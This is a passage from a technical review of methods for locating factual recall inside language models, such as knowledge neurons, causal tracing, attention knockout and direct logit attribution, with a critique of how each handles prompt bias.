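In one such experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to replace facts, for example by giving a person a different birthplace. They first dropped any neuron that served 10% or more of the relation's facts. They then subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output vectors of the remaining neurons and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons. They measured side effects by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less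 well. Perplexity rose by 8.4 on other facts of the same relation and 7.2 on other relations, compared with 10.1 and 4.3 for random neurons. A random neuron may be almost inactive on the prompt, so that editing it does little. Random neurons with activations as high as those of the selected neurons would have been a stricter control.

Dai and colleagues also collected web texts to see what activates the neurons. Average activation was 0.485 in texts that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object hidden, and 0.019 in texts that mentioned only the subject, with a random word hidden. The two groups also differ in the kind of word hidden, so a neuron that is active whenever the answer should be a city could produce much of the difference between these averages. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), a sentence calling Dublin the capital produced an activation of 5.77, while one calling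 it an iconic destination produced 1.27, which shows that the neurons respond to more than the two names.

### Grammar neurons pass the same filter

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". For each of 283 determiner-noun combinations, they inserted the combination into all 1,000 sentences, hid the determiner, and searched for neurons the sentences shared.

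In BERT-base, one neuron in the tenth layer appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". A neuron in the eleventh layer appeared for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. Setting the tenth-layer neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less probable, along with words that were not in the search, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often comes before plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not only a grammatical rule.

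By the method's measures, grammar was about as localised as facts. To get two to five neurons, Niu and colleagues needed a sharing threshold of 62% to 78% for six grammatical patterns and 52% to 81% for six ParaRel relations. Both kinds of neuron were in the top layers.

They argue that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. One reason is that the neurons rarely determine the answer. Suppressing them reversed BERT's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests on two larger models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time. Their other reason is that edits made with ROME, a method that rewrites MLP weights in the middle layers, can fail to carry over when a statement is reversed or reworded. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2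 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

Unedited facts may not meet the standard set by the second reason either. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled fewer of its encoded facts when the questions included reversed ones. A small effect from suppression is also ambiguous, because other components may take over. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found evidence for this at the level of layers. For most of the facts they examined in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, at least two separate sets of layers could each process the subject well enough to produce the answer.

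The grammar result is the stronger part of the critique because it shows that the filter keeps whatever the prompts have in common. This was grammatical number in the grammar experiment, but in ParaRel it could be the fact, the relation or the type of answer.

### Paraphrases often share few neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* assumes that paraphrases of a fact share its neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on ParaRel with GPT-2 and two Llama models. They found the neurons for each paraphrase separately, then calculated what share of all the neurons found for a fact appeared for more than one paraphrase. They classed a fact as inconsistent if this share was below a fixed threshold. To test whether the neurons served the fact in general, they erased the neurons found for one paraphrase and tested the model on the others. A higher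 score in the last two columns means the erasure carried over better to the other paraphrases.

| Model | Inconsistent by all three scoring methods | Carry-over, consistent facts | Carry-over, inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The percentages depend on the threshold, but the overlap is low even among the facts classed as consistent. In Llama 3 8B, only 16% of the neurons found for those facts with Dai and colleagues' scoring method appeared for more than one paraphrase. Erasing the neurons for all paraphrases together raised the carry-over for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

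Chen and colleagues come closest to replying to Niu and colleagues. They still study neurons but conclude that, for most facts, neurons are specific to the query and attention selects among them. They also found that weakening the strongest attention scores lowered the activation of the query's neurons much more than that of other neurons. The low overlap could also arise because many high-scoring neurons respond to the wording and have little to do with the fact, a problem the paraphrase filter was meant to correct.

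Neurons can also score highly on nearly every prompt. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) used integrated gradients to score neurons in the last MLP sublayer of GPT-2 small on 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. If all their scores were positive, zeroing any one of them alone should have lowered that probability. Either the ranking included negative scores, or the neurons' joint effect differs greatly from the sum of their separate effects, as Vig and colleagues found for gender bias. Balogh concludes that integrated gradients scores reflect a neuron's influence on the answer rather than whether it stores the fact. The experiment is small and covers one layer, and BERT may behave differently. But a neuron that scores highly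 on nearly every prompt would also pass a filter based on paraphrases.

Single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that each neuron mixes several meanings, and that features extracted with a sparse autoencoder affect factual answers more strongly than neurons do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into more separable parts.

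### Does the paraphrase filter remove prompt bias?

The filter can remove a bias specific to one wording. BERT-large gave three different birthplaces for Adriaan Pauw under three wordings, and a neuron behind only one of those answers would fail the 70% threshold. But the filter can miss a bias that the paraphrases share. Suppose every birthplace template makes London more probable for any subject, and one neuron is responsible. For someone born in London, this neuron scores highly on every paraphrase, so the filter keeps it as a knowledge neuron for that person's birthplace.

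Comparing facts may not expose the mistake. The score is computed for the correct answer, so the same neuron would probably score below zero for someone born in Paris, because it favours London. It would then appear only on the lists for people born in London and look specific to them. The small overlap between facts of the same relation (1.23 neurons) therefore doesn't rule out prompt bias. The extra filter used before editing wouldn't remove the neuron either if London were the answer to fewer than 10% of the relation's facts.

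Other neurons that pass the filter serve a whole relation. When Dai and colleagues erased the 20 most common knowledge neurons for birthplaces, perplexity rose by 107% on birthplaces and by 1% on other relations. For work locations, the increases were 141% and 10%. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B and 13B by looking for those whose activation distinguishes one relation's prompts from those of others. For most of the 12 relations, switching off the top 3,000 neurons lowered accuracy on new facts about different subjects, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

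Neurons like these could survive any number of paraphrases, but they aren't necessarily a source of prompt bias. They may tell the model to look up a birthplace, which exact recall also requires, or they may favour certain cities. A fall in accuracy fits both. To separate them, one could score each neuron for the same answer with and without the subject:

$$\text{score}(\text{London}\mid\text{subject, template})-\text{score}(\text{London}\mid\text{masked subject, template}).$$

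A neuron that favours London regardless of the name would score similarly in both cases and largely cancel out. None of these studies made this comparison. The comparison would not separate name cues from the stored fact, since masking the subject removes both.

The closest experiment reverses the design, keeping the subject fixed and varying the attribute in the prompt. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They measured activations at the end of the name instead of at the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known people and places, whereas the knowledge neurons in BERT were mostly near the output.

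To test recall, they compared the answer's log-probability for the real subject with its log-probability when unfamiliar names replaced the subject, which corrects for much of the template's influence. Multiplying the Obama neuron by −3 cut this measure from 1.0 to 0.123 for Obama and only to 0.996 for Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a clear effect specific to their subject. Reversing a neuron's sign is a stronger intervention than switching it off, so these figures aren't comparable with the 29% drop in BERT.

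Yona and colleagues then replaced the name with "X" and activated the subject's neuron there. On 109 questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer when given the name, the correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron. The template was the same in both conditions, so its bias can't explain the difference. But they chose the activation strength separately for each subject, which may inflate the result. The effects were also weaker in the other six models they tested.

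## Restoring hidden states after the subject is corrupted

Dai and colleagues searched for facts only at the gap, where BERT gives its answer, and left the subject unchanged. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position and layer of GPT-2 XL. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name with random noise.

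### Three runs of one prompt

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle", the procedure is:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researchers save the *hidden state* (the residual-stream vector) at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and leave the other words alone. The noise is normally distributed, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.
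3. In the restored run, they corrupt the name again but overwrite the hidden state at one position and layer with its clean value. The model computes everything after that point without further interference.

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the correct object $o$ in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run. As in the Conti example, the total effect is $P(o)-P_*(o)$, and the indirect effect of a hidden state is how much restoring it raises the probability of $o$ above $P_*(o)$.

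GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt has 480 hidden states to restore. Meng and colleagues repeated the process for each prompt with ten samples of noise. Because prompts differ in length, they averaged the results for each kind of position, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt.

The noise has to be strong. With a third of the usual standard deviation, the total effect became very small, leaving little to attribute to individual hidden states. Two other kinds of strong noise produced smaller effects that were still large enough to trace.

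### The facts in the sample

The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built from ParaRel to test methods for editing a model's facts. Each of its 21,919 records gives a true fact and a false object for the same relation, so an edit might, for example, change the Space Needle's location to Paris. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt, which the edit should affect, and ten prompts about other subjects with the same true object, which it should not affect. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22% of the 7,500 records used to compare editing methods.

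Tracing requires facts that the model gets right. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue CounterFact prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and kept a text if it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. Everything before the object became the prompt, so a prompt can end in words that the model wrote. They averaged their results over 1,000 such prompts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports that the published collection, Knowns, contains 1,209 facts. Because a correct completion was enough to qualify, the collection can mix exact recall with guesses and answers cued by names, a problem that *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* examines.

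### An early peak and a late one

The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The indirect effects peaked at the last token of the subject and at the last token of the prompt.

| Restored activations | Position | Layer at the peak | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
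| One hidden state | last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | last subject token | 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | last subject token | not given | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | last token of the prompt | 32 | 8.0 |

The last figure comes from the paper's appendix, where restoring attention raises the probability to 16.5%. The appendix also gives a lower figure for the hidden state. Restoring it around layer 15 raises the probability to 15.0%, a gain of 6.5 points instead of 8.7, but restoring this single vector still recovers about a third of the loss.

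The researchers found the late peak unsurprising. The model reads its answer from the last position, so restoring the final hidden state there brings back the original prediction whatever happened earlier. The early peak was a new finding. They hypothesise that the middle MLP layers receive a representation of the subject at its last token and add stored properties to it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well.

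The claim about MLPs depends on restoring several layers together, because restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues restored windows from four layers below the centre to five above it, so the peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that restoring a window makes the effect look more concentrated than summing single-layer effects does.

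Meng and colleagues found better evidence for the MLPs' role by restoring a hidden state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. We would expect this if a clean early state helps because the middle MLPs process it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no similar change. The researchers also tested the hypothesis by editing MLP weights with ROME, although it is disputed whether tracing is a good guide to editing.

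Individual prompts vary a good deal from the averages. The important token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Windows" for the developer of Windows Media Player. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, it was "Madame", which looks more like a name cue than a lookup of a particular person. Niu and colleagues reran the method with the original settings and report that many individual factual traces don't show two distinct sites.

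The size of the early peak also depends on how the researchers corrupt the name. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, on 145 pairs of prompts for GPT-2 XL. The MLP peak near layer 16 was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce, but they don't conclude that the peak is an illusion. They found tentative evidence of such states in a different task, where GPT-2 small must identify which of two people received something. Part of the gap may arise because noise removes the information that the subject is a landmark, while a swap removes only the information about which landmark it is.

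### What subject corruption cancels out

One trace in the original paper doesn't fit the account of stored facts. Restoring any window of MLP outputs within the subject's name made no decisive difference, and GPT-2 XL seemed to depend on the word "performing" in the prompt to predict that the person played the piano. Meng and colleagues call this a typical low-confidence trace. It looks like prompt bias, which causal tracing is poorly suited to finding.

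The template is intact in both runs, so $P_*(o)$ includes any probability that the template gives to "piano" regardless of the subject. Both effects subtract $P_*(o)$. The numbers below are invented.

| Main source of the answer | Clean | Corrupted | Total effect | One state restored | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Subject | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

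The model assigns both answers the same probability, and both could pass the selection for tracing. But in the first row, the subject contributed only 0.02 of that probability. The trace shows how it did so and leaves out the template's role in the other 0.38.

Facts like the first one also have little influence on an average. If nine facts out of ten were of this kind, the average indirect effect would be 0.028, and the tenth fact would account for two thirds of it. The map of layers and positions would look much the same as for a sample of recalled facts, but fainter. Some researchers instead divide each indirect effect by the total effect. Both facts then score 50%, so the template-driven answer gets full weight in a map that doesn't show the template's influence.

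In the real data, 8.47 of the 27.0 points (31%) remained after corruption. This remainder can't be treated as the size of the prompt bias, because some of it may come from information about the subject that the noise failed to remove, and the noise may itself change how the model processes the template. The average also doesn't show whether most facts kept a little probability or a few kept nearly all of it.

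The cancellation is exact only if the template and subject make separate contributions and the researcher measures them on a suitable scale. Suppose that the template contributes $t$ to the log-odds of the answer and the subject contributes $s$. Removing the subject lowers the log-odds by $s$, whatever the template. The change in probability, however, is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t+s)}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

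which does depend on $t$. With $s=1$, a subject raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.62 under a favourable template, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 under an unfavourable one. A template can therefore make the subject's effect look about seven times larger without showing up in the trace as a cause. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the scores of two answers before the model converts them to probabilities, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the correct answer. This would also reduce the distortion here, but it wouldn't reveal the template's pull, which is still the same in both runs. Swapping the subject for another one has the same limitation.

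The early peak at the last subject token also can't show bias from words after the subject, because GPT-2 XL computes each hidden state only from the current and earlier tokens. In "Dante was born in", any bias from "was born in" must therefore enter at a position after "Dante". Only words before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Dante is", could already have influenced the hidden state at "Dante".

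### Corrupting the template instead

Adding noise to the template while leaving the subject intact would measure everything the wording contributes, including the relation, the type of answer needed, and any bias toward particular answers. The total effect would be large even for an unbiased template, because corrupting "was born in" would remove the information that the answer should be a birthplace.

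Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, ran this experiment on 1,000 facts. They added noise to the words expressing the relation and restored clean MLP and attention outputs one position at a time. The table gives average indirect effects in percentage points. These are averaged over all layers, so they aren't comparable with the peaks Meng and colleagues report.

| Restored position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
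|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words before the subject | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Last subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| First relation token after the subject | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model processes the relation mainly at the relation's last token, from the early layers to the middle-late ones. But this is also the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so a large effect there is expected whatever the experimenter corrupts. The tiny effects elsewhere are also hard to interpret, because if several words together express the relation, restoring one may do little while the others are still noisy.

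Meng and colleagues had tried a partial version, extending the noise to the first token after the subject. The early peak stayed at the last subject token, but the effects became somewhat smaller, which they attribute to the model being less able to read the relation. Because this test adds noise to the subject and the template together, it can't separate their contributions.

Neither experiment isolates prompt bias from the meaning of the template. A better comparison would use two equivalent templates, each with the subject intact and corrupted. In this invented example, the figures are the probability of the correct answer:

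| | Subject intact | Subject corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Template B | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Template A adds 0.28 whether the subject's name is intact or corrupted, as prompt bias would. If the templates' probabilities differed only when the name was intact, the better explanation would be that A helps the model use the name. Patching activations from one template's run into the other's could show where the bias enters. Comparing templates with the subject both intact and corrupted follows Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to confirm a proposed mechanism using prompts that vary everything it is supposed to depend on. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues made this comparison.

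### Replications in GPT, Llama and Qwen models

Researchers have repeated the subject-noise experiment on many other models. Their results help show whether the two peaks occur in models generally, but none of these studies tests for prompt bias because they all leave the template intact.

Meng and colleagues found an early peak in the MLPs of GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a noticeable effect at the last subject token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, found that holding attention in GPT-J at its corrupted values barely changed the effect of restoring hidden states, so the early attention is probably not essential. It may help the model recognise that several tokens form one name.

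Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tracing 17 models on 100 correctly answered CounterFact prompts. Restoring early MLP outputs had a large effect in the GPT and Llama models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built from a Qwen model of the same size, restoring early attention outputs had the more prominent effect. The researchers then restored the hidden state while holding either the attention or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, in the layers where that component's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much this reduced the average indirect effect.

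| Model | MLPs held at corrupted values | Attention held at corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

By this measure, MLPs matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one is blocked. They therefore set the attention or MLP outputs to zero at the last subject token, in five neighbouring layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 output tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered this count substantially in the two Qwen-based models, and zeroing early MLPs did so in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B.

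They conclude that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on MLPs to recall facts, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. The last test doesn't measure recall of the fact itself, because a word can be related to a subject without being the answer to the question. Early attention could also help restore an answer without being necessary for it, as in GPT-J. The Qwen pattern persisted in 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, which suggests that attention does more than join the pieces of long names.

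The division between families isn't clear-cut either. Early attention had a marked effect in GPT-2 Large, and Llama-3.2-3B depended on it when the researchers set outputs to zero. Across the larger set of Qwen models, both early attention and early MLPs had sizeable effects. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences. The DeepSeek models inherit much from their base models, so results from those built on Qwen don't independently confirm the Qwen results.

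Park and Jo also traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the Knowns facts it answered correctly. They found the main early effect in the MLPs and a secondary one in attention. The early MLP peak therefore seems to occur in Qwen too, with attention contributing more than in GPT-2 XL.

### Models that don't simply read text from left to right

Park and Jo were mainly interested in *masked diffusion models*, which start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. Like BERT, these models use the text on both sides of a masked token. They compared LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with the Qwen model used to initialise it. They placed eight masks after each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask.

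All four models had an early peak at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late peak where the model gives its answer. The table shows the height of the early peak as a percentage of the total effect, with each model's facts divided into thirds by the model's confidence in the clean run.

| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.6 | 65.4 | 85.9 |
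| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 17.7 | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 68.9 | 77.0 |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 33.6 | 34.1 | 52.6 |

The peak was in the same place in the diffusion models as in Llama and Qwen, but much weaker. Differences in confidence don't explain this, since among facts with similar clean probabilities, LLaDA's peak was still only 18% to 57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Setting MLP outputs to zero gave nearly the same ranking of layers as tracing did, with correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

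Park and Jo infer that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. Another possible reason is that the noise spreads further. Every position can attend to the corrupted name, including positions before it, so one clean vector has more damage to offset. Because attention in LLaDA and Dream runs in both directions, the hidden state at the last subject token can also reflect the words that follow, which is impossible in GPT-2 XL with a template like "[X] was born in". The early peak therefore can't rule out an influence of the template at that position.

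Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 further trained on mixed speech and text. They took 754 prompts from Knowns and made spoken versions with a synthetic voice. With written prompts, the trace was almost identical to the original Llama model's. With spoken prompts and written answers, the effects were far weaker and more diffuse, although some effect remained around the subject.

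Modica and colleagues don't take this as proof that the model recalls facts differently from speech. They had to estimate which stretch of audio contained the subject, and a speech recogniser made errors on 19% of the words in the synthetic recordings. SpiritLM also divides speech into short sound units, so restoring one unit may bring back much less of a name than restoring one text token. Modica and colleagues report indirect effects without dividing by the total effect, so the trace would also look weaker if corrupting a spoken name lowered the answer's probability less than corrupting a written one.

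*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) examines the late site in two newer models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, and raises a question about how much detail tracing can provide. These models replace each MLP with a set of smaller networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers corrupted the subject, restored the experts' combined output at the last token of the prompt, and measured the gap in score between the true object and CounterFact's false one.

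On 128 held-out facts per model, restoring layer 44 of 48 in Qwen3 widened this gap by 0.90, and restoring layer 19 of 32 in Mixtral widened it by 0.46. In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the effect. In Mixtral, the expert selected in advance did worse than the other active expert, and the effect seemed to depend on the two experts together. A strong effect from restoring a whole layer therefore doesn't imply that a single component within it is responsible.

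Lu and colleagues included a control that the earlier studies lacked, inserting the Qwen3 expert's contribution from a different fact into the corrupted run. This changed the gap by −0.03, compared with +0.46 for the matching fact, so the recovery wasn't a general benefit of adding clean activations at the last position. The control can't distinguish recall from a name cue, because both would differ between subjects. The study also wouldn't have found many answers driven by the template, because Lu and colleagues traced only prompts on which the noise made a sufficient difference. That filter would tend to exclude a fact whose probability fell only from 0.40 to 0.38.

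## Separating the subject's contribution from the relation's

Corrupting the subject's name leaves the template's influence out of the trace. Another approach keeps the whole prompt intact and cuts the attention links from each part of it to the last token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They selected prompts that the model completed correctly, in the same way as Meng and colleagues.

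### Blocking attention to the subject or the relation

To get its weights, an attention head computes a raw score $s_k$ for each position $k$ that it can read, then converts the scores so that they add up to one:

$$a_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

*Attention knockout* sets $s_k$ to minus infinity for chosen positions, which reduces their weights to zero and redistributes the lost weight among the remaining positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues blocked the last token, "by", from attending to either "Beats Music" or "is owned". They did this for every head in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, or five in GPT-J, centring the window on each layer in turn.

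Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports a similar drop from blocking the subject in Mamba models, which are not transformers.

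Part of the 60% drop has nothing to do with the subject. In GPT-style models, blocking the first token of a prompt causes a large drop whatever the token is, and many prompts begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, blocking the subject caused a drop of up to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%, although the separate peaks for subject and relation remained.

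The relation's positions can also contain information about the subject, because every token after the name can attend to it. Choe and colleagues found signs of this in their causal traces. In all the models they tested, the word right after the subject had a larger effect when the subject was a single token. Blocking "is owned" may therefore remove information about Beats Music. It also removes the question, so the 35% to 45% drop can't be taken as the size of the prompt bias.

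### What the subject's hidden state contains

To see what the last token could be reading, Geva and colleagues used the *logit lens*, a technique from a 2020 blog post. It takes a hidden state $h$ from a middle layer and passes it through the output layer as if the model had finished:

$$p=\text{softmax}(Eh),$$

where $E$ is the output matrix and softmax is the conversion used above for attention weights. The result is a probability for every word in the vocabulary. At the last token of "Iron Man", in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the most probable words include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

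Geva and colleagues took the top 50 words for each subject and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above other positions. Setting the MLP outputs at that position to zero in ten early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This supports Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that MLPs add stored properties to the subject, a process Geva and colleagues call *enrichment*.

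But a related word isn't necessarily a recalled fact. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The model may have added words that tend to go with Southeast Asian names in general. The logit lens is also approximate, especially in early layers, because the output layer was trained to read final-layer states.

### How attention picks out one attribute

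When a state suggests armour, comics and Marvel, the model still has to select the answer to a question about who owns Iron Man. Geva and colleagues therefore applied the logit lens to attention's output at the last token. They counted an *extraction event* whenever the top word matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, extraction events occurred in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs' output.

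In these events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention wasn't simply copying the most prominent word. Geva and colleagues propose that the relation information already at the last token works as a query that selects the matching attribute from the enriched subject.

| What the last token can't read | Prompts with an extraction event by attention (%) |
|---|---|
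| nothing blocked | 68.2 |
| the subject | 30.2 |
| everything outside the subject, including itself | 31.5 |
| everything except itself and the last subject token | 44.4 |

The second row matters most for prompt bias. For 30.2% of prompts, attention in some layer still ranked the answer first when the last token couldn't attend to the subject's name. The experiment doesn't show whether information about the subject arrived through the words between the name and the last token, or whether the template makes that answer likely for any subject.

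Extraction from the subject also doesn't have to be exact recall. Geva and colleagues searched the fixed weights of the attention heads for links between the tokens of a name and the answer, and found one in 30% of GPT-2 XL's extraction events. One of the heads that most often extracted answers links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "oglu" to "Turkish". Another links "van", in the name of the theologian Philippus van Limborch, to "Amsterdam". These are name cues, but they count as stored associations in this analysis.

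Wrong answers can depend on the subject as much as correct ones do. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured attention's contribution from the subject to the last token in Llama 3 8B. The contribution was large for both correct answers and wrong answers associated with the subject. It was consistently lower for wrong answers with no such association, which probably include many errors caused by the template.

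### Adding up the contributions to one answer

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes enrichment, relation transfer and extraction as the "canonical picture". Later work has refined this picture by showing that several mechanisms add together. The main source for this is *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), which studied Pythia-2.8b, an open left-to-right model, on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. The study kept only prompts where the model ranked the correct answer in its top ten predictions. It found similar components in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model.

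Their method, *direct logit attribution*, works because the residual stream is a running total and the output layer is linear apart from a rescaling step. The score of a word $y$ before conversion to a probability (its *logit*) is therefore roughly a sum with one term per component:

$$\text{score}(y)\approx\sum_h\sum_k a_{h,k}\,(x_kW_h)\cdot u_y+\sum_\ell m_\ell\cdot u_y .$$

Here $a_{h,k}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $k$, $x_k$ is the vector it reads there, $W_h$ is the head's fixed matrix, $m_\ell$ is the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and $u_y$ is the output vector for $y$. The formula leaves out the rescaling and the last token's input vector. Each head's term is a sum over positions, so Chughtai and colleagues could split it into a part read from the subject and a part read from the relation.

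They call a head a *subject head* if the subject part of its contribution to the correct answer is on average more than ten times the relation part, and a *relation head* if the ratio is reversed. The rest are *mixed heads*. They acknowledge that the cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the table gives the contributions of two mixed heads to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome". The published totals differ slightly from the sums of their parts.

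| Head | Read from | Italy | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 22 | subject | 0.960 | 0.722 |
| | relation | 0.304 | 0.220 |
| | total | 1.257 | 0.938 |
| Layer 26, head 8 | subject | 0.963 | 1.110 |
| | relation | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| | total | 1.072 | 1.206 |
| Both heads | | 2.329 | 2.144 |

On its own, the head in layer 26 favours Rome, which is associated with the Colosseum but isn't a country. Adding the other head puts Italy ahead. Relation heads and MLPs then raise the scores of countries in general. In the model's final ranking, Italy is first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania has no special connection with the Colosseum, so it probably ranks second because of components that respond to "in the country of".

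Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These percentages leave out several components that lowered the score, which is measured relative to the average word. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct answer). The table shows the increase in loss for four of the relations.

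| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |
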